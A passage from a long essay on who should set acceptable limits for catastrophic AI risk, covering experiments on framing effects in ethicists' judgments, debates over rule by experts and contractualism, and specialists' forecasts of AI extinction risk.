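A third possibility is that neither program is better. Program A leads to 400 deaths, and so does Program B on average, since 2/3 of 600 is 400. Ruth, who compares expected deaths, would have no reason to prefer either, so she could choose based on the wording without making a moral mistake. Daniel gives extra weight to a loss that leaves nobody alive, so he should choose Program A however it is worded. The survey did not record how many philosophers thought the options equally good. But only about 31 percent of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured consequentialism, and not all of them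 would count lives as Ruth does, so indifference between the programs probably does not explain the 47-point gap.

The tie still limits what we can conclude about AI from the result. Wording probably matters most when the considerations on each side are closely balanced, and the experiment did not test whether wording could persuade ethicists to accept a plainly terrible gamble, such as a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone for a modest benefit. The result is more troubling for a choice between limits of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, where few people start with a firm view.

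David Mandel offers another defence of the philosophers. He suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the safe option is better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. People who knew about framing effects would presumably have realised that the numbers were meant to be exact, yet the wording affected them just as much.

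No kind of expertise that Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured made a detectable difference. Sixty-two percent of the philosophers had heard of framing effects, 13 percent claimed expertise on them, and 26 percent said they already had a stable opinion about such cases. None of these groups was clearly less affected, though they were small enough that a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Telling participants to consider other descriptions did not help either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say the result surprised them, and that they are still inclined to think people with enough expertise would not be swayed much.

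The gap narrowed when participants reached their second case, having just answered a similar one in the opposite wording. Their choices were then closer to an even split, perhaps because some of them noticed the similarity and tried to be consistent. A committee setting a limit on AI risk could copy this by requiring every option to be described both as a chance that people will die and as a chance that they will survive. This would take little effort and would not require anyone on the committee to be a moral expert.

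Wording usually affects moral judgments less than it did here. A meta-analysis by McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgment with nearly 50,000 participants. The average framing effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. By a standard conversion, the philosophers' gap in the disease and meltdown cases is about 1.1 standard deviations. Choices between a sure loss and a gamble with many lives seem unusually sensitive to wording. This is a problem for setting a limit on catastrophic risk, which involves choices of that kind.

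### An effect that did not last

Tobia and colleagues tested whether participants' moral judgments depend on who is acting. In one case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and the captain offers to release the rest if a visitor named Jim kills one himself. Some participants read about Jim, while others read the same story with "you" in his place. A second experiment made the same comparison using the trolley case and a bystander named John. Almost no moral theory permits you to do something but forbids Jim to do it in identical circumstances, so a difference between the two groups' judgments would again be a sign of error.

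| Percentage answering yes | About "you" | About Jim or John |
|---|---|---|
| **Obligatory to shoot one villager:** undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| **Obligatory to shoot one villager:** philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| **Permissible to divert the trolley:** undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| **Permissible to divert the trolley:** philosophers | 89% | 64% |

Philosophers' answers differed from undergraduates', as the expertise defence predicts, but philosophers seemed to have the opposite bias rather than none. Tobia and colleagues considered whether philosophers might believe they have better motives than Jim. They replied that a defender would have to show both that philosophers believe this and that it is true. Studies of ethicists' conduct give little support to the idea that their motives are better.

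The effect is now doubtful. Only 62 philosophers answered the question about Jim, so if the two groups were about equal in size, the whole difference came from around eight people. The undergraduates' answers about the trolley came from *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 2008). Florian Cova and colleagues repeated that study in 2018 and did not get the same result. A later experiment on ethicists and laypeople also found no effect in either group.

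Tobia, Stich and another colleague reported that the smell of Lysol, a disinfectant, influenced philosophers' moral judgments. But other studies of this type have generally failed to hold up, according to Horvath (2022) in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, makes the same distinction for people in general. Smells and dirty desks do not seem to change our moral views much, but the wording of the disease problem does.

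### Five biases at once

In 2021 the philosophers Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann published *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a broader test that they had registered in advance. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five cases, each designed to trigger a different bias. Some participants read versions intended to make them agree with a moral claim, and the others read versions intended to make them disagree.

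In the case called Focus, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers. Carl, standing on a pier, can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman in its way. Participants said how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. Another case, Prospect, was a version of the disease problem. The remaining three tested whether people treat the same loss differently when it belongs to a different mental account, whether adding an irrelevant option changes their choice, and whether it matters who is acting.

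Across the five cases combined, the manipulation affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was larger for laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In the individual cases, only Prospect had a significant effect on philosophers, while both Prospect and Focus had one on laypeople.

Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that moral philosophers have an advantage in some cases, especially Focus. This may be right, but the evidence is weak. Schwitzgebel asked whether they had corrected for testing five effects at once, and Wiegmann replied that the lay result for Focus would no longer be significant if they had. Also, an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing significantly from each other. Their other conclusion, that nobody can predict without experiments where philosophers will do better, seems safer.

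Philosophers may have handled a choice between five deaths and one better than other people did, but wording still affected their judgments when one option was a gamble with many lives. Setting a limit on AI risk is more like the gamble, so the philosophers' advantage, if it exists, is of little use there.

Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested a different sort of consistency, using the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined machine that gives people a lifetime of blissful but artificial experiences. Some laypeople refuse to enter it themselves but would advise a stranger to do so. According to Horvath, philosophers were somewhat more consistent than laypeople across versions of the case, but 29 percent of the philosophers gave inconsistent answers.

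### Are these the judgments that matter?

Regina Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* (Rini) that the early experiments tested the wrong kind of judgment. Philosophers aim to rely on what John Rawls called considered judgments, which are confident, stable and attentive to the facts of the case. They do not claim that all their intuitions are reliable. A skilled philosopher might have the same unreliable first reactions as everyone else but be better at discarding them.

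She also finds the results puzzling. Most ethicists have known the trolley problem for years and have probably taught it. We would expect them simply to repeat the opinion they already hold, whichever case comes first, even if they had formed that opinion under the influence of some bias long ago. Since some of them did not, Rini looks for an explanation and considers four:

1. They did not really know the cases, so they were not experts in the relevant sense.
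2. They answered carelessly and failed to recognise the cases.
3. They had never made up their minds, and the survey forced them to choose.
4. They had made up their minds, but their judgments change over time.

Only the fourth threatens the expertise defence, and only if the philosophers do not realise that their judgments are unstable. An ethicist who knows that her judgments about trolley cases are unstable can avoid relying on them in her arguments. Rini cites an experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which laypeople were less confident in the judgments that the order of the cases affected more, so people may have some sense of which of their judgments are unreliable.

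Rini was responding to the studies from 2012 and 2013, and the larger study in 2015 partly met her objection. Philosophers in that study who reported expertise and a stable opinion were affected about as much as the rest. But the study did not retest the same philosophers months later, which Rini recommends, or measure how confident they were in each answer. Fifteen seconds of compulsory reflection is also far less than the two years the Warnock committee spent on embryo research. The experiments are good evidence about ethicists' quick reactions but much weaker evidence about their considered advice.

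These experiments are also limited because they first show each person only one version of a case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such designs cannot by themselves measure how widespread framing effects are. The 47-point gap means that wording would change the answers of roughly half the philosophers or more, but it does not show which ones. Wording may have had no effect on some of them, and a government would want to find those people before asking for advice.

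Knobe offers a more sympathetic reading of framing effects in general. He finds the safe option right in the "saved" version and the gamble right in the "die" version, but he is also sure that the answer must be the same in both. These three intuitions cannot all be correct, but each can be stable, as an optical illusion persists after we recognize it. On this view, the participants had run into a conflict they had not noticed, and their judgments were not drifting at random. Finding such conflicts and arguing about how to resolve them is a large part of what philosophers do. Horvath similarly recommends that philosophers always argue for their judgments about cases instead of relying on intuition, however strong.

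That would make the experiments weaker evidence against philosophers' skill in analysis, but it does little to support the view that ethicists simply see the right answer more clearly.

### Experts in other fields

Susceptibility to these effects does not prove that someone lacks expertise. Horvath notes that even chess masters show certain order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a study in which intelligence analysts were more prone than college students to the framing effect in the disease problem. They also mention an analysis of many experiments that found no significant difference between types of participant. So there is no reason to assume that a technical researcher or safety specialist would have done better than the philosophers on the meltdown scenario.

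Chess masters, however, have other evidence of their skill. Horvath calculates that an average international master loses to an average club player in only about 0.6 percent of games. With that record, a small order effect hardly matters. He calls this kind of expertise mastery and distinguishes it from immunity, which means being less prone to bias than other people without necessarily judging much better overall. He argues that philosophers' intuitions show neither.

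His case against mastery is that philosophers and laypeople give fairly similar answers, whereas chess masters and amateurs do not. This is suggestive but not decisive, because two groups can also agree when both are right. If Archard is correct that philosophers draw on the same common-sense morality as everyone else, we should expect similar answers. Even then, a government would gain little by asking for an ethicist's intuitions instead of the public's.

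Some philosophers still defend expert intuition. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers get enough feedback on their intuitions to improve them, and Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think the expertise defence can be partly vindicated. But feedback from other philosophers can teach someone to agree with the profession without bringing them closer to the truth. Tobia and colleagues also point out that most methods philosophers might use to check a moral intuition rely on further moral intuitions.

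### Language models and a newspaper ethicist

In a 2025 study in Scientific Reports, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared moral advice from OpenAI's model GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They reported that Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* measured what readers thought of the advice, as the word "perceived" indicates, and the credentials problem applies to readers of a language model as much as to anyone else. They may have responded to a clear structure or a sympathetic tone, which are useful in an adviser but can accompany bad advice. The column also deals with the everyday dilemmas of people who write to a newspaper, so even a real advantage there might not extend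 to a choice about catastrophic risk.

Consistency can be tested without relying on readers' opinions. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with ordinary Americans. The models favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more than people did. Most of the models, unlike the people, also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when a question was reworded to ask about the opposite action. A model might therefore impress readers more than an ethicist does and still fail a consistency test that ordinary people pass.

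Developers have replaced all of these models with more capable ones, which may be more consistent. Researchers could easily test this because a model, unlike a philosopher, can answer one wording of the meltdown case and then the other with no memory of its first answer, and they can repeat the test as often as they like. But a model that gave the same answer every time could still be wrong about the case.

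## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide: the debate over rule by experts

Nobody has shown that ethicists, AI researchers or language models judge catastrophic risk better than other people. Even if a few dozen people were far more reliable than the rest of us at judging what chance of catastrophe is worth running, it would remain an open question whether they would have the right to set the limit for everyone else. Philosophers discuss this question in the wider debate about epistocracy, which means rule by those who know more, or a larger share of political power for them.

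### A board and a legislature

Suppose twelve of these people sit on a board in a country of 80 million. A developer there wants to build the AI system that Ruth and Daniel argued about, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The system can be expected to save 10 million people, 800,000 of them in that country. The board would forbid it because they think no AI system should carry a risk of extinction above 1 in 10,000, but the legislature would allow it because they prefer a limit of 1 in 100. The other 7.92 billion people in the world have no vote in either body.

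The two bodies may be doing the same calculation. Each divides the number of lives the system should save by the number extinction would end, but they count different people.

| Whose lives count | Lives saved | Lives lost in extinction | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's citizens | 800,000 | 80 million | 1 in 100 |
| Everyone alive | 10 million | 8 billion | 1 in 800 |
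| Everyone alive and 100 billion future people | 10 million | 108 billion | 1 in 10,800 |

The legislature set its risk limit by counting only its own citizens, while the board counted everyone alive and everyone who might live later, then rounded the result. Ruth, who counts everyone alive, would call the legislature's limit too loose and the board's too strict, though she would allow this particular system. Suppose the board is right and Ruth and the legislature are wrong.

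### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best argument for obeying such a board in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz describes the puzzle as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities exist to help the people under them do what those people already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* lists several conditions for this. The first, which Raz calls the normal justification thesis, is that you would act better on the reasons that apply to you if you let the authority guide you. Raz adds that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for yourself. Limiting the risk of extinction would surely meet that condition, though choosing a spouse would not.

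Applied to the board, the argument runs like this:

1. The developer already has a duty not to expose people to unjustified risks.
2. The board judges which risks are justified more reliably than the developer does.
3. So the developer will fulfil its duty more reliably by treating the board's limit as binding than by using its own judgment.
4. So the board's limit binds the developer.

This conclusion holds even if the developer never agreed to any of this and no law created the board. It is also stronger than Enoch's claim that we should sometimes defer to a moral expert. Raz thinks an authority's directive replaces the reasons it was based on, much as an arbitrator's ruling replaces the two parties' arguments. The developer can still think that 1 in 10,000 is too strict, but may not act on that opinion.

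Authority of this kind varies from person to person. Raz observed that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Similarly, a researcher who judged catastrophic risk as well as the board does would have no reason of this kind to obey it, and many researchers would probably believe they did. Under the thesis, the legislature also loses its authority over anyone who would do better by following the board. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis is inadequate as a test of whether a democracy is legitimate.

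*Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) examines a counterexample from Stephen Darwall and Raz's reply to it. Darwall's general objection is that a person who ignores good directions may be foolish without wronging whoever gave them. This objection has less force when a mistake would kill other people, because those people can demand that the developer take care. But they can demand it on their own behalf, and it is unclear why that should give the board a right to be obeyed.

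### Why one board could not bind everyone

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, builds an argument much like Raz's to find where it fails. He imagines that you have a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board cannot resuscitate you but can tell another passenger how. The passenger ought to do what the doctor says because the doctor says it. The doctor doesn't need to know anything about ethics, since the passenger already has a duty to save your life. Viehoff allows that once citizens have voted to make it a duty to avoid spreading a disease, a government's chief scientist might have similar authority over how to do so.

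A technical researcher could have the doctor's kind of authority over AI. If developers already had a duty to keep risk below 1 in 10,000, a researcher could tell them which tests and safeguards that required. But the limit is more like an ordinary law, which is meant to settle what people must do, all things considered. The board needs moral expertise to set the limit on grounds of expertise, and Viehoff thinks this makes two conditions very hard to meet together.

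The first is that people must be able to identify the expert more reliably than they can answer the original question. Otherwise, obeying the expert will not make up for their own poor judgment. This brings back the credentials problem. Raz required that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

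The second is that most people must have reason to obey the *same* expert. Someone who cares about future generations will probably find the board's record impressive, while someone who thinks that only living people matter will see a series of mistakes and look for other experts. Each might do well to follow some expert, but then no expert has authority over both of them. General virtues such as fairness and freedom from bias are easier to agree on, but too many people have them for everyone to settle on the same twelve people.

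People might obey the board without knowing why it deserves obedience, as children obey their parents simply because they are their parents. Suppose that by custom everyone obeyed whoever held the title of Risk Commissioner, and that the commissioners happened to be wise. Viehoff expects such arrangements to decay, because ambitious people would pursue the title without becoming wise, and the public would not notice because it never knew that wisdom was the reason to obey.

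His argument depends on how much people disagree. Citizens with very different moral views might all recognise that a board was right to reject a 1 in 10 chance of extinction. They are much less likely to agree that it chose correctly between 1 in 800 and 1 in 10,000.

Viehoff is more willing to accept the authority of experts who hold an office that people already have reason to obey. He doubts that expertise entitles anyone to office, since an expert who deserves recognition could get a prize instead. But voters may reasonably prefer a more reliable candidate, and an official's good judgment benefits the people governed even if they cannot detect it. The legislature could therefore pass a law that makes the board's limit binding, much as Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its powers by law. Developers would then have to obey the board because of the law, but in the example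 the legislature has not passed one.

### Estlund's objection

In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007) accepts that political decisions can be better or worse, and that certain people are more reliable at telling which are which. He calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that these people therefore have a right to rule, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

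Estlund allows for justifications of political authority other than consent, but he requires any justification to be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. A view can be qualified and still be false. Even if the pope knows God's will, that knowledge cannot justify his ruling over an atheist who doubts it, because the atheist is neither crazy nor vicious. But the objections of someone who thinks his own race should rule the others do not count. Estlund gives no full list of what disqualifies a view, so much remains open to dispute about which objections count.

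Many thoughtful people believe that someone who never exists loses nothing. By assumption they are mistaken, but their view is surely qualified, so the board cannot claim authority over them on the grounds that it counts future people correctly. The legislature's position also has a problem. A government may plausibly spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but giving foreigners' deaths no weight when deciding whether to risk killing them seems closer to a disqualified view.

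Estlund still has to explain why anyone should obey a legislature that gets things wrong. Fairness alone is not enough, because a coin toss is fair but nobody would make laws that way. He thinks a procedure must do better than chance at finding good answers, though it need not be the most accurate available. He compares this to a jury trial. A jailer who privately believes that a prisoner is innocent may not free him, because a proper trial is reasonably good at finding the truth and people can accept it as a way to decide. A democratic law can bind people in the same way even when it is unjust.

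On this view, the legislature could forbid a developer to run a risk of 1 in 50, and the developer would have a duty to obey. Estlund says there must be limits to how bad a binding law can be but does not try to locate them. A law requiring people to stand aside while someone takes a 1 in 100 chance of killing everybody may well exceed those limits. Estlund (2019) takes up the related question of how robust the requirement of democracy is when an alternative would do better.

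*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's objection does not block every kind of rule by experts. The paper offers another reason to doubt that expertise brings authority: the options available may depend on who is choosing. For example, people might be safer under a legislature's risk limit of 1 in 1,000, enforced by inspectors and courts, than under an expert board's better limit of 1 in 10,000 if developers ignored it.

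### Biases that come with competence

A government might hope to avoid arguments about who is wise by choosing people on a criterion that everybody accepts, such as education, but their decisions may be no wiser. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund considers John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. He grants that a better-educated population would govern itself more wisely, other things being equal. But the educated may also be disproportionately rich or white, and associated biases could cancel the benefits of their education.

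Mill's defenders could correct for that by giving the extra votes to a sample of educated people that matched the population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that this group might still contain a higher proportion of racists than the population at large, and no survey could reliably detect the difference. The group might also have some harmful bias that nobody has thought of. Given the history of such schemes, including the literacy tests that kept black citizens from voting in the American South, he does not think it unreasonable to reject the scheme on those grounds. If rejecting it is reasonable, the scheme fails his test, whether or not the bias exists.

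A legislature could pick its board from every region and income group and still end up with twelve people unusually excited by AI or unusually frightened of it. The same suspicion applies to legislators, since people who seek office are hardly typical. Estlund is not sure he would want to reject the extra power of legislators and appointed officials, but he objects to justifying extra power by superior wisdom. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further, arguing that a well-functioning representative democracy is itself a form of epistocracy and that it escapes objections of this kind.

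Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, give a statistical reason to worry that experts could be worse judges than the public even if their knowledge improves their judgment. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because those at high risk are the ones who take them. Similarly, suppose that ten years in AI safety raises a person's chance of choosing the right limit by 10 percentage points. If the people drawn to the field would otherwise choose correctly 50 percent of the time, and everyone else does so 65 percent of the time, the specialists will reach only 60 percent.

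These numbers are invented, and the bias could just as easily run the other way. Ingham and Wiens conclude only that we have no reason to expect the more competent group to choose better, not that the public would. Their argument would not apply to a board whose members we somehow knew to be reliable, but it shows that a government could infer little about the members' reliability from their qualifications.

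### A right to competent decisions

Jason Brennan (2011) considers the question from the perspective of the people subject to a decision. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that no government should enforce their verdicts, even if the defendants happen to be guilty. He generalises this into the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, if the decision or the people making it are incompetent or morally unreasonable.

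Brennan bases the principle partly on a right not to face undue risk. A physician who chose a drug by reading the letters in a bowl of alphabet soup would wrong the patient, even if it turned out to be the right drug. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares the right to competent government with a defendant's right to a fair trial.

Brennan thinks this avoids the expert/boss fallacy, because the principle only determines who should *not* be boss. He concludes that countries might require voters to pass an exam. He accepts for the sake of argument that an exam would fail Estlund's test of acceptability, but thinks this would be a minor injustice, comparable to a voting age that excludes some very capable 17-year-olds. He also admits that governments might abuse the exam, and suggests that a single American state try it first. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* he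 argues that certain forms of epistocracy entirely avoid the charge of favouring the advantaged.

The analogy with juries is weaker than he suggests. A court can question twelve jurors cheaply, but testing millions of voters would be expensive and would give the party in power a chance to exclude its opponents. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* would put most of the burden on political parties, because voters can easily choose competently if all the parties are sound.

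Whatever it implies about elections, the principle fits catastrophic risk well, since the decision could cost people their lives and they cannot walk away from it. It applies to anyone who makes the decision:

- Legislators would violate it if they voted for 1 in 100 without reading the estimate, or if they ignored foreigners out of contempt for them.
- A chief executive would violate it by releasing a system mainly because a competitor was about to, however well the executive understood the technology.
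- The board would violate it if it copied its limit from nuclear regulation without asking whether a rule for local accidents suited extinction.

Brennan says that a jury's careless verdict should not stand merely because the jury decided its other cases well. By that standard, the Brookhaven physicists' distinguished careers would not excuse their remark about a comfortable margin of error.

Even if the principle disqualifies both the legislature and the executive, it does not give the board, or anyone else, the right to decide in their place. It might mean that nobody may impose the risk until some competent body has considered it properly. This is demanding, but reasonable when the delay is a few months.

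### Aims, means and blind deference

Thomas Christiano, in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), would have citizens choose their society's aims and leave the means to politicians, officials and experts. One reason is that, in a passage Brennan quotes, Christiano says citizens would need "an immense amount of social science" to judge the means well. The other is equality. According to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016), Christiano thinks that disobeying a democratic law in effect means "treating myself like a god or the others like children". A board that overruled the legislature would seem to treat citizens the same way.

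A risk tolerance looks like an aim because it expresses how much safety people will give up for how much benefit. The three limits in the table differ only because of whose lives count, and no expert is needed to do the division. But a limit can also be a means, like the 0.1 percent limit that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission derived from its aim of avoiding significant additional risk. In the same way, the legislature could decide that foreigners and future people count fully and ask the board what limit follows. The board would answer 1 in 10,000, this time with the legislature's authority.

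But whoever turns an aim into a number makes further moral choices along the way, as the Commission did. Few legislators have settled aims about extinction, and some may find out what they think only when they see what each aim implies. A legislator who votes to count future people equally might change her mind on learning that doing so would rule out a system that would save 10 million lives. Setting the tolerance therefore belongs mainly with setting the aims, but the board would have to show the legislature each choice it had made, and the legislature would have to be able to reverse it.

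Cristina Lafont objects to arrangements that leave citizens out of this exchange. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues against blind deference, in which people must obey decisions they have no control over. Deference to a board that answers to nobody is blind in this sense, but deference to an official you can question and remove is not. She also thinks that bypassing the public tends not to achieve its aims, because a better law does not change anyone's mind. If most voters still think 1 in 100 is acceptable, they will resent the board's limit and may elect a government that abolishes it.

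Lafont makes the same objection to letting a randomly selected assembly of citizens decide for everyone else. The objection counts against giving a panel of ordinary citizens the final say, however well it judged. The panel could still advise, and its reasons might persuade people who would not listen to specialists.

Other writers want experts to decide because the public misjudges risks. *The 'Better Argument' in Legitimate Risk Governance*, which deals with natural disasters and similar dangers, finds such proposals flawed in practice and hard to reconcile with political legitimacy. It favours public deliberation to correct distorted perceptions. But deliberation takes time, and a developer may be ready to go ahead next month. A legislature could therefore let a board delay projects but not approve them. A mistaken delay could lead to many deaths if the system would have produced medicines,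 but the legislature can end a delay, whereas extinction is irreversible.

### Exposing people who have not agreed

The argument about authority concerns who may give orders to the developer. A farmer in another country is not being given orders, but she faces the same 1 in 1,000 chance of death as the citizens who elected the legislature. A legislature's authority over its own citizens does not entitle it to endanger other people. A town's vote to dump poison in a river may settle the matter among its residents, but it does not justify endangering the people downstream.

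The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks by other people's actions. If the right had no exceptions, nobody could drive a car. Hansson therefore allows an exposure if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but they all benefit from the roads. The farmer endangers nobody with AI and, as Daniel pointed out, will never use the system or its medicines, so her exposure does not meet the condition.

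Asking for the farmer's consent does not settle whether to build the system. Doctors let people refuse treatment, which works because the treatment mostly affects the person who refuses. When a decision affects 8 billion people, somebody will always refuse. Abandoning the system does not solve the problem, because a patient whom it would have saved can object just as strongly. If both the farmer and the patient have a veto, the developer may neither build the system nor leave it unbuilt.

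One reply is that only the developer's action imposes a risk, while the patient dies of a disease that nobody gave him. This is a serious point, and most people think killing is worse than failing to save. But a government that forbids the system is also acting, since it uses force to stop someone who would have supplied the medicine. A veto that covered only new actions would also protect existing arrangements, good or bad. Estlund similarly objects that if politics required unanimity, one obstinate person could preserve an injustice.

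Contractualists try to replace the veto with a comparison. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. To reject a principle reasonably, a person needs an objection stronger than other people's objections to the alternatives. The comparison is between individuals, so many small objections do not add up to outweigh one large one.

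Johann Frick and some other contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. On this version, the farmer has a strong complaint because she bears a 1 in 1,000 risk for no benefit. But if the developer had to share the medicines equally with the whole world, each person would have a 1 in 800 chance of being saved by the system and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by it, so everyone's chance of survival would improve by 1 in 4,000. The farmer might then no longer have a reasonable objection, and Hansson's condition would be much closer to being met.

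This result counts against both bodies. The legislature's limit of 1 in 100 would fail, since no sensible person would accept that risk in return for a 1 in 800 chance of being saved. The board's limit would deprive every living person of a better chance of survival. The board set it for the sake of future people, but for a contractualist, people who never come to exist have no complaint. Someone who agrees with the board about future people will see this as a defect in contractualism.

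Other contractualists look at what will actually happen to people, so they give a death its full weight if we know that somebody will die, even if we do not know who. If each of 8 billion people ran a separate 1 in 1,000 risk, about 8 million of them would almost certainly die, and each would have a complaint at full weight. The extinction gamble will probably kill nobody, so these contractualists seem to treat it more leniently than the near-certain loss of 8 million people, which is the opposite of Daniel's view. They have trouble with extinction because they consider people one at a time, and no individual loses more by dying along with everybody else.

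### People abroad

A developer who stays below 1 in 10,000 complies with both limits, so nobody has to settle whether the board has authority. That question arises only when a developer wants to exceed the limit the board advises while staying within the legislature's, as this one does. The legislature has decided not to stop it, and the board has no right to. The legislature's permission makes the risk legal in that country, but the developer may still be wronging the farmer.

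Giving her a vote would be one remedy. Some democratic theorists think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. On this view, the whole world should vote on a risk of extinction, and the country's 80 million citizens would be 1 percent of the electorate. A treaty between governments is more realistic, although many governments do not represent their people well.

Until something like that exists, Christiano's argument from equality does not apply to the farmer. She can reject the legislature's decision without setting herself above her fellow citizens, because the legislators do not represent her and never gave her opinion equal weight. A citizen such as Daniel may have a duty not to obstruct a project his own legislature has approved, but she and her government have no such duty. They have no duty to obey the board either, but the board, unlike the legislature, can at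 least justify its limit to her in a way that counts her life.

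## What AI specialists know about the size of the risk, 2022 to 2026

The board and the legislature disagreed about how much risk to accept, but both assumed that the system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. No real AI system has an agreed figure like this. Technical researchers and safety specialists are the obvious people to ask for one, and if they deserve a special say in setting the limit, it is probably because they know the odds. They know more about AI than most ethicists or legislators do, but it is less clear that this knowledge lets them estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

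### When practice produces good judgment

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) came out of a disagreement between two psychologists. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions are often right. When they compared notes, they found that they largely agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. They set two conditions:

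- The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues about what will happen.
- The expert must have had an adequate chance to learn those clues, which takes practice and good feedback.

Nurses who care for newborns meet both conditions. Infected babies show early signs, and a nurse sees many babies and soon finds out which were ill. Some nurses could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did. Experts who make long-term political forecasts do not meet the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed such experts for years and found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible.

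Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe seems to fail both conditions. No AI system has killed a million people, so nobody has learned which signs come before such an event, and the systems keep changing. Specialists also get hardly any feedback, because the lack of a catastrophe so far is consistent with a risk estimate of 10 percent as well as one of 0.1 percent.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches came true. A safety specialist may have the opposite problem. If the developer fixes everything she warns about, she cannot find out whether the harm would have happened otherwise.

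These conditions apply to intuition, but people can sometimes calculate a risk they have never experienced. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had never seen an atmosphere burn, but they had a theory of how hot gas gains and loses energy. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system more capable than its developers would behave. Specialists have to judge how soon such systems will arrive, whether they will pursue harmful goals, and whether people could stop them. Much of this is intuition, even if they then multiply their estimates to get an overall probability.

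Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because it often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on its quality. A detailed story about AI taking over can be persuasive for this reason, as can a tidy argument that it never will.

### The 2022 tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Later that year, Karger and Tetlock helped run a forecasting tournament on the subject for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions.

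From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were specialists in these fields, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked through four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to share their best arguments. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, explains that a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years.

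The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. We would expect the gap to have narrowed if one side had just been missing some facts.

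By 2025 some of the shorter-term forecasts could be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters had done so by more than the specialists. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

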